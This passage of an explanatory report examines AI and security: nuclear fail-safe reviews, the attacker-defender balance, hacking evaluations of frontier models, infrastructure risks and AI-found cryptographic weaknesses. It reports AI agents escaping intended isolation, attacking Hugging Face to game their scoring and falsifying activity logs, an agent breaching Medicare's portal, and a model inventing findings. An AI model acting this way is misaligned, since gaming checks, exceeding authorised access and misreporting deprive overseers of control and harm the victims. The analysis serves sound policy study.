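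The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent fail-safe reviews of its nuclear systems. These reviews look for ways weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without permission. The organisation argues that the reviews now need to cover AI, because older ones were based on the assumption that engineers could test a system thoroughly and that it would then behave as designed.

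A government can begin such a review without a treaty or a rival's consent. Reviewers could trace every piece of evidence in a warning back to its sensor, to make sure that apparently separate confirmations don't come from the same one. They could also check what happens when an AI system fails, and whether officers can still do the work without it.

Qualified reviewers would be hard to find. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. The software also changes quickly, so a review every few years could miss a dangerous update unless each important change led to a new test. Because the results would mostly be secret, a review could make a country's weapons safer without reassuring its rivals.

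If a government plans to launch its missiles before incoming warheads arrive, its leaders may have only minutes to decide, however reliable the warning system is. Reviewing the software cannot give them more time. Making the missiles harder to destroy, or giving up the plan to launch on warning, would let them wait until they knew whether the attack was real.

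## Does AI help attackers more than defenders of computer systems?

The computers that warn of missile attacks and those that run hospitals and power stations all have software flaws. The offence-defence balance in computer security is how much of an advantage attackers exploiting such flaws have over defenders protecting against them, when both sides put in equal effort. A tool that finds flaws helps both sides, but an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaws, write repairs and install them on every affected machine.

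If a company's software has 200 serious flaws and the company has a 99% chance of repairing each one in time, it still has an 87% chance of missing at least one. Attackers face a similar problem once they are inside, because they usually have to take many steps without getting caught. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each of ten steps, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 35% of the time.

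Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks that for now AI helps attackers more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI system can keep trying until it succeeds. Defenders seldom get a clear result, and they work on systems that people are using. A bad repair can shut down a company just as an attack can, so someone has to weigh each change and answer for it. The NCSC is building a network of AI agents called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses in government systems and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

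### The race between repair and attack

Before the AI agents of 2026, a secret flaw could stay useful for years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 of them in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered about 6% of them a year. Skilled hackers typically needed 22 days to write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in.

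When a developer releases a fix for a security flaw, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is in danger. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time from the fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. But organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed as already in use by attackers, and 8% remained unfixed after a year, according to Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches.

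A simple model shows how these times interact. Suppose half of the remaining unrepaired machines get the repair every *h* days, and attackers need *t* days to produce an exploit. Then:

average time a machine is exposed = 1.44 × h × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

| Time to repair half the machines | Exploit ready after 63 days | Exploit ready after 5 days | Exploit ready at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Almost none | 4 days | 7 days |
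| 55 days | 36 days | 75 days | 79 days |
| 2 years | 2.7 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

For organisations in the middle row, attackers doubled the exposure by cutting their time from 63 days to five. An AI system that wrote exploits instantly would add only about five more days, because attackers already have most of the advantage that speed can give them. Faster repair could make a much larger difference. Cutting the repair time from 55 days to five would reduce the exposure from 79 days to seven, even against instant exploits. The model favours defenders, since it leaves only 1% of machines unrepaired after a year.

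The table covers one flaw at a time, but AI also increases the number of flaws people find, and staff cannot install hundreds of repairs as quickly as a few. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month. The NCSC had already told organisations, in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, to expect repairs for problems that had built up over decades.

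Over a longer period, finding flaws faster should help defenders. Developers can search their own code before they release it, when attackers cannot yet use its flaws. Stockpiles of secret flaws should lose their value. At the rate Ablon and Bogart measured, a state with 100 secret flaws would still have about 75 after five years. If AI helped outsiders find half of the remaining flaws each year, the state would have about three. This assumes that programmers and AI systems don't add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones.

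Power, water and hospital systems will probably be the last to benefit from AI-assisted defense. A utility may have to shut down equipment to install a patch, and must test the patch first because a mistake could cut off its customers. Some industrial controllers stay in use for decades, long after their makers have stopped supplying patches. Hospitals often cannot change the software in a medical device without the manufacturer's help. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and caused an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

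In 2025 the NCSC predicted a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and those that could not. In its November 2026 press release *Cyber chief*, it warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place, which is a problem of money and management as much as of AI.

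### What the latest models can do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair their software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits.

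Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview could often write exploits that gave it full control of a program, which older models could rarely do.

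The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May 262% more, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. But in curl, a very widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

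Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both help defenders, whose engineers would otherwise spend much of their time on false reports. The curl result is also mildly encouraging because it suggests that developers who check a program often enough can leave little for a stronger model to find.

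Only one of the tests Epoch AI used was explicitly about defence, so the results can show that AI is getting better at attack, but not whether it is improving faster at attack than at defence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models try to break into simulated company networks to test whether they can carry out a whole attack. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview performed clearly better than earlier models in these long simulations. AISI found that a later version completed one network in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

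AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one without human help in every completed run. That network had stronger security than the earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

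AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team matters most, because noticing an intruder partway through is one of the defender's main advantages. But a $50 attack doesn't have to succeed often to be worth trying. If alert defenders on a real network cut the success rate to 1%, an attacker would spend about $5,000 per break-in.

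Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models have exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The NCSC responded to the December result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing software fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

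Programmes such as Glasswing try to give defenders a head start. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In the model above, if developers released every repair on the first day of a four-to-seven-month head start, organisations that repair half of their remaining exposed machines every 55 days would still have 7% to 22% exposed when it ended. A utility that takes two years to repair half its machines would still have more than 80% exposed.

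### Attacks outside the laboratory

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

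If people have to do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets. The hackers gained less than that because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so they had to check everything. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts and warning victims as it identified them. It could do this because the hackers were using its service. No company would be watching hackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

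For most of 2026, software makers released fixes at record rates, but officials saw no comparable rise in attacks. That seems to have changed. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting several parts of the economy, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap models and tools originally made for security testing, and they exploited only known weaknesses.

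This fits the theory that attackers gain first, mostly at the expense of people who neglect basic security. But a rise in attacks that use AI is not necessarily a rise in attacks overall, since some of the hackers would have attacked without AI.

AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known flaws. About 1,200 agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and aimed to trick the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal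 the answers.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Its investigators may have missed things, because they had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the main model involved was an internal prototype it never intended to release. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, unnamed sources told reporters that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

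An earlier break-in took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

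The agency took about 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the incident for nine days. The government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and that officials investigated whether three other government systems had also been affected.

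The delays are more worrying than the stolen statistics. Even after the agent's developer described the flaw to a government agency, the agency needed five days to confirm it, when AI could complete a whole simulated attack in hours. Martin reports that during the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's agents, also reached real systems during security tests, and that most of these break-ins used basic methods.

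### Why cyberattacks have killed so few people

Breaking into a network does not in itself hurt anyone. The most damaging cyberattacks so far have been expensive and disruptive, but people have recovered from them fairly quickly.

| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | The city lost about a fifth of its power | About an hour |
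| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide, by a White House estimate | Days to weeks for most large victims |
| Synnovis, a British medical laboratory company, June 2024 | Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments | Several months |

Western governments blame Russia's military intelligence service for the first three. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. One of them was Maersk, which carried almost a fifth of the world's container trade. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 other computers in ten days. Its staff worked by hand in the meantime, and the volume it shipped fell by only about 20%.

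Cyberattacks have killed some people, mostly by disrupting health care. A London hospital trust found that a delayed blood test during the Synnovis attack contributed to one patient's death. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 older patients. A cyberattack that killed a million people would be thousands of times deadlier than all of those attacks combined.

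Cyberattacks have killed few people, partly because most of them damage data rather than machinery, and data can be restored from backups. Russia has done far more harm to Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones than by hacking. Many essential services can also run by hand for a while, and power plants have mechanical safety devices that work without software. Equipment also varies from one power or water company to the next, so hackers have had to spend months preparing an attack that might work against only one of them.

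Attackers also limit the damage they do, because criminals want victims who can pay and states usually prefer to spy or to save their access for a war. In 2024 the NCSC and American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. The American agencies believed that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years without disrupting services, and that it was preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict.

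AI could weaken some of these protections, the most important of which is probably the variety of equipment. An AI system that can study an unfamiliar network in hours makes it much easier to prepare separate attacks on hundreds of utilities. AI can't stop an engineer from closing a switch by hand, but utilities that automate more of their work may employ fewer people who know how. AI also doesn't change the interests of most criminals and states, but it could give abilities that once required a large intelligence service to a small group that does want mass casualties.

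### A long failure of essential services

To kill very large numbers of people directly, a cyberattack would probably have to shut down several essential services across a large area for months. Electricity is the most important, because water pumps, fuel stations, telephones and refrigerators depend on it. Hospital generators usually have only enough fuel for a few days. If power stays off for weeks, the engineers trying to restore it may also run short of fuel and lose contact with one another.

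Many computers can fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The failure was accidental, and most organisations recovered within days. An attacker who could do the same to the computers that control electricity grids would not have to defeat each company separately. An attacker might also break the encryption that protects a software update and forge one.

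Making a power failure last is harder than causing one. An attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or break into systems again as fast as engineers restored them. A large transformer can take two years or more to replace, and few countries keep many spares. Researchers have shown that hackers can damage some machinery through its controls, and the Stuxnet attack destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. But nobody has used a cyberattack to destroy equipment across a whole national grid.

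Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, gives some idea of how deadly a long blackout could be. Almost the whole island lost power, and it took about 11 months to reconnect everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the hurricane and its aftermath caused 2,975 extra deaths, or 0.09% of the island's roughly 3.3 million people. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths.

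A national blackout could be much worse than that, since Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from outside. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress in 2008 that losing the country's infrastructure might leave only about 30 million survivors, roughly the number he thought a rural economy could support. He admitted there was no experience to base this on. His estimate assumes that neither repairs nor foreign help would arrive in time. The death toll it implies is about 900 times the estimate based on Puerto Rico.

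Both estimates concern a single country, but an existential catastrophe would require the failure to spread to most of the world and the survivors never to recover. War makes this easier to imagine, because bombs could destroy equipment while hackers delayed repairs, and other countries might be unable or unwilling to help.

Some of the best protections work even if AI helps attackers break in. Utilities can keep spare transformers and practise running equipment by hand, and hospitals can store more fuel and keep paper procedures. These measures also help after storms and ordinary computer failures, so they are worth having even if a months-long cyberattack is very unlikely.

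### Intruders in nuclear networks

A cyberattack that does little damage itself could also lead to mass death if a nuclear-armed state mistook it for the start of a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had this kind of danger in mind when they linked cybersecurity to existential risk through relations between states.

The cybersecurity dilemma is most dangerous in nuclear warning and command networks, where an intruder who is only watching for a launch could later use the same access to prevent one. The network's owner may also doubt that it has found every intruder and worry that its missiles won't work when needed.

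Suppose that in peacetime 98 of every 100 intrusions into a state's warning network are spying and two are preparations for an attack. If a crisis makes preparations 25 times as common and leaves spying unchanged, there are 50 preparations for every 98 cases of spying, so preparations make up 34% of intrusions. They may look exactly like the harmless intrusions of a month earlier. If AI also made spying ten times as common, only 5% of intrusions would be preparations, and the state would have less reason to panic about each one. But it would have about seven times as many intrusions to interpret, and so more chances to misjudge one badly.

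In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. Russia's 2020 statement of its deterrence policy listed attacks on sites needed for nuclear retaliation as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons. These warnings should discourage deliberate sabotage, but they also make a misunderstanding more dangerous. The danger is greater where one system, such as a warning satellite, serves both nuclear and conventional forces, as James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

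Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that secret access also causes the bargaining problem Fearon described. A state that has secretly disabled part of a rival's nuclear command becomes more confident in a crisis, but the rival becomes no more cautious because it doesn't know about the sabotage. AI that finds more ways into networks could make such secret access more common.

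Nuclear command networks are better protected than the systems that AI agents have broken into so far, and much of their equipment is not connected to the internet. That doesn't guarantee safety, since Stuxnet reached a plant that was not connected either. But no public evidence shows that AI has entered a nuclear command network, and a state that discovered an intruder would usually have time to investigate and telephone its rival. The risk is much higher if the state discovers the intruder during a war or at the same time as a missile warning.

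The incidents of 2026 suggest that an AI agent might enter a military network even though no government or criminal told it to, a possibility that older writing on the subject mostly ignored. If the Medicare agent had entered a rival's defence ministry network during a crisis, American officials would have had to persuade that rival that a private company's software had done it by accident. They could not have explained it at all for the first several weeks, because OpenAI took that long to notice the actual intrusion. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear hotlines for dangerous cyber incidents as well, but a hotline helps only if the government on the other end knows what its own companies' agents have been doing. A rule that companies must monitor their agents and report break-ins within hours would make the hotlines more useful without requiring a treaty.

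## Can AI break encryption before it is replaced?

In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had studied for years. Some of the findings are still secret, but they worried the US government and several large technology companies enough to speed up the replacement of older public-key cryptography. There is no public evidence that an attacker has used any of them to read a message or forge a signature. Whether anyone ever does depends on how quickly the attacks improve and how quickly engineers can replace the cryptography in use.

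### What would fail

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a shared secret key, then encrypt everything else with that key. An eavesdropper who broke the public-key step would learn the shared key and could read the rest, even if the encryption that uses that key had no flaws.

Public-key cryptography also proves identity. The browser accepts the bank's website as genuine because a certificate authority, a company that checks who controls each website, has signed its certificate. Someone who could forge the authority's signature could impersonate the bank or almost any other website.

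Signatures also protect software updates. A phone or an industrial controller checks for its maker's signature before it installs an update. An attacker who could forge the signature would still have to deliver the false update, perhaps by breaking into the maker's servers, but the device's check would no longer stop it. The attacker could use a forged update to crash millions of computers, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did by accident in 2024.

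Secrecy is harder to protect than signatures, because breaking encryption also exposes messages that someone recorded earlier. A forged signature is useful mainly while devices still accept that signature scheme, so replacing the scheme before anyone breaks it prevents most of the harm.

Some systems avoid these dangers. Armed forces, for example, can hand out secret keys in advance, and messages encrypted with those keys do not depend on public-key cryptography.

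### Flawed code, weak mathematics and quantum computers

Most security failures come from mistakes in software, not from weak cryptography. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) cites Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let attackers read keys and passwords from the memory of web servers. The mathematics behind the encryption was sound, and server operators could fix the problem by installing a corrected version of the program and changing their keys.

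A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption scheme affects every product that uses the scheme, however carefully its programmers worked. Engineers can sometimes compensate with longer keys. Otherwise they have to replace the scheme, which usually means changing the software at both ends of every connection.

The two oldest families of public-key cryptography in wide use are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could break both, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one, and doing so would probably take years and a great deal of money, which should give some warning. A mathematical discovery that made it possible to break either one on ordinary computers might come without warning, because it would need no new machine and the discoverer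 could keep it secret.

Governments have been preparing for quantum computers for more than a decade. According to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to save their money for quantum-resistant schemes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, published the first standards for such schemes in 2024. Agreeing on the replacements therefore took nine years, and most organisations had not yet begun to install them.

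### HAWK, RSA-896 and the elliptic-curve seeds

The first important AI result of 2026 was an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

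Halving a key's strength reduces an attacker's work by far more than half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a scheme with 128 bits of strength should take about 2^128 steps to break. At 64 bits it would take 2^64 steps, 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. Nobody had deployed it, so no one's messages or devices were at risk. But an AI model had found in days a weakness that two years of human review had missed.

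Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896. RSA-896 is an 896-bit number from a list of public challenges that test how hard factoring is. Real RSA keys are usually at least 2,048 bits long, and Ivezic considers those still out of reach for ordinary computers.

Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, according to the usual estimate for the best publicly known method. If attackers' computing power doubled every two years and the method never improved, they would need about 70 years to close that gap. RSA-896 was only about seven times as hard as the 829-bit number that researchers factored in 2020. The record is therefore little threat to RSA-2048, which would be in danger only if someone found a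 much better method or built a large quantum computer.

The October result made an old worry about the NSA less serious. Designers generate a standard elliptic curve from a starting number called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds for curves in a US standard from 2000 without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency knew of a secret weakness in certain curves and had tried seeds until one produced a curve with that weakness.

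Searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the curves' seeds came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to trace them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. A backdoor is now much less plausible, but an honestly chosen curve can still have a weakness that nobody knew about.

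### The lattice papers of 30 November

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some problems about lattices with hundreds of dimensions seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST based two of its main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on these problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the schemes faster than those built on unstructured lattices but might also give attackers something to exploit.

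On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, presenting results that unreleased Claude models found. One paper describes a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The other three support the security of lattice-based cryptography, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with outside cryptographers, who assessed them in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They called the new attack's importance asymptotic, meaning that it concerns what happens as keys grow without limit. An attack that is faster on large enough keys can be much slower on keys of the size people use. The table compares two hypothetical attacks.

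| Key size, *n* | Old attack: 2^n steps | New attack: n^100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^800 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,200 |

The new attack is much better at the largest size, but the old one is better against a key of size 256. Neither is practical at any size in the table. Cryptographers call an attack like the new one galactic because it would be an improvement only on problems far too large for anyone to solve.

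The real attack is galactic too. Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That number has more than 300 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Older attacks on the two standards need far fewer operations but are still far beyond anyone's reach. Stronger versions of the standards add more components of the same size, but the new attack gains its advantage only as each component grows.

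The Cryptography Incident Review Group still expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter for real keys. Anthropic looked for a practical version and did not find one. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which the company said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. According to the review group, other researchers recently built on an OpenAI result about the limits of computation to find attacks on structured lattices that are, in theory, slightly faster on ordinary computers.

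Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was. The review group wanted everyone else to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. Staying with RSA or elliptic curves would be riskier, because breaking them would take a far smaller quantum computer than running the new attack.

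### The secret findings

Two days later the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. It did not name the companies or the cryptography (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

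On the same day, 2 December, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which said that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the faster transition in a separate statement, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

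In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses had nothing to do with the lattice papers, contrary to what many people had assumed. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Neither company is publishing its methods.

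Outsiders have tried to infer from the NSA's technical advice which schemes are affected. The agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but it still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a temporary measure. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, including the P-256 curve many websites use for their certificates, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Because the NSA reported no great progress in building quantum computers, he also infers that the attack works on ordinary ones. Bellovin takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has not made factoring easier.

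Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the same list shows. The NSA had already recommended P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA before any of these discoveries, so it might have given the same advice without them. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually recommends only one scheme of each type, and that leaving others out does not mean they are insecure.

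On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced moves away from P-256. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will reject website certificates issued under any certificate authority that uses a P-256 key. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about one in four current web certificates were issued under such authorities, though nearly all of them will expire before the deadline.

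Google would be unlikely to set a deadline 102 days away for a routine improvement, so its decision supports Valsorda's inference. But browser makers may partly be reacting to the same hints as everyone else. According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Google gave no reason, and Mozilla's cryptographers said nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They were assuming a substantial advance in breaking at least one widely used scheme with ordinary computers, and thought it might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets if a well-funded state used it.

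A new attack might be practical only for a few attackers and a few keys. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, too many to be practical. Suppose a new method needed only 2^85. A rich state might manage that for a few keys, but a criminal gang could not. The same improvement would leave a 384-bit curve needing about 2^128 steps, so the larger curve would be safe until someone found a better attack. If a state could afford to break only 20 keys, it might choose those of certificate authorities, since each would let it impersonate many websites. Chrome's new rule covers the authorities' keys and leaves websites' own P-256 keys alone for now, which makes sense if attacks are possible but very expensive.

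The public evidence on the main claims is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic, OpenAI and US agencies confirm it |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not the software | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm it |
| An attacker could exploit them without a quantum computer | Outside experts infer it, and Mozilla assumes it |
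| They affect P-256 | Outside experts infer it, and one cites an unnamed source |
| AI has broken RSA | Rumour only, and the NSA still accepts RSA as a stopgap |
| Criminals can now read ordinary people's encrypted traffic | No public evidence |

The unnamed source spoke to security expert Bruce Schneier, who then wrote that P-256 was "broken". As Soghoian notes, Schneier added that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. They often call a scheme broken once an attack needs fewer steps than the designers promised, even if it would still take longer than the age of the universe.

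### Harvest now, decrypt later

An intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and wait until it can read them. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. It matters more the longer a message has to stay secret. Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, but he is not worried about who might read his Amazon purchase history by then.

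The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. Let X be the number of years a message must stay secret, Y the years it will take to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and Z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if:

X + Y > Z

Suppose messages must stay secret for 15 years, replacing the encryption will take five, and a break will come in 12. The secrecy period and the replacement time add up to 20 years, eight more than the time until the break. A message sent today would be exposed for the last three of its 15 years. One sent at the end of the fifth year, just before the replacement was finished, would have to stay secret until year 20, so attackers could read it during the last eight years of that period.

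The table shows the effect of an earlier break or a faster replacement. Signatures, by contrast, are at risk only if the break comes before the replacement is finished.

| Break comes after | Replacement takes | Longest exposure of a 15-year secret | Time when forged signatures would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 5 years | 8 years | None |
| 12 years | 1 year | 4 years | None |
| 3 years | 5 years | 15 years | 2 years |
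| 3 years | 1 year | 13 years | None |

Finishing the replacement in one year instead of five prevents forgery in every case, but it does little to protect secrets if the break comes after three years, because an eavesdropper would already have recorded a year of traffic. An organisation with long-lived secrets therefore has to change how it agrees on keys before it changes its signatures. For most other people, signatures probably matter more, since few of their messages would interest a spy in ten years but a forged software update could harm them immediately.

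AI makes Z, the time until encryption is broken, both shorter and harder to estimate. When people expected only quantum computers to break RSA and elliptic curves, they could follow the machines' progress and adjust their plans, but they cannot observe an unreleased AI model working on a mathematical problem in a company's data centre, still less one in a foreign intelligence service. AI could also shorten Y, the time needed to replace the encryption, by helping engineers find old cryptography in large programs and rewrite the code, but it cannot replace hardware that can't accept new software.

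### Deadlines

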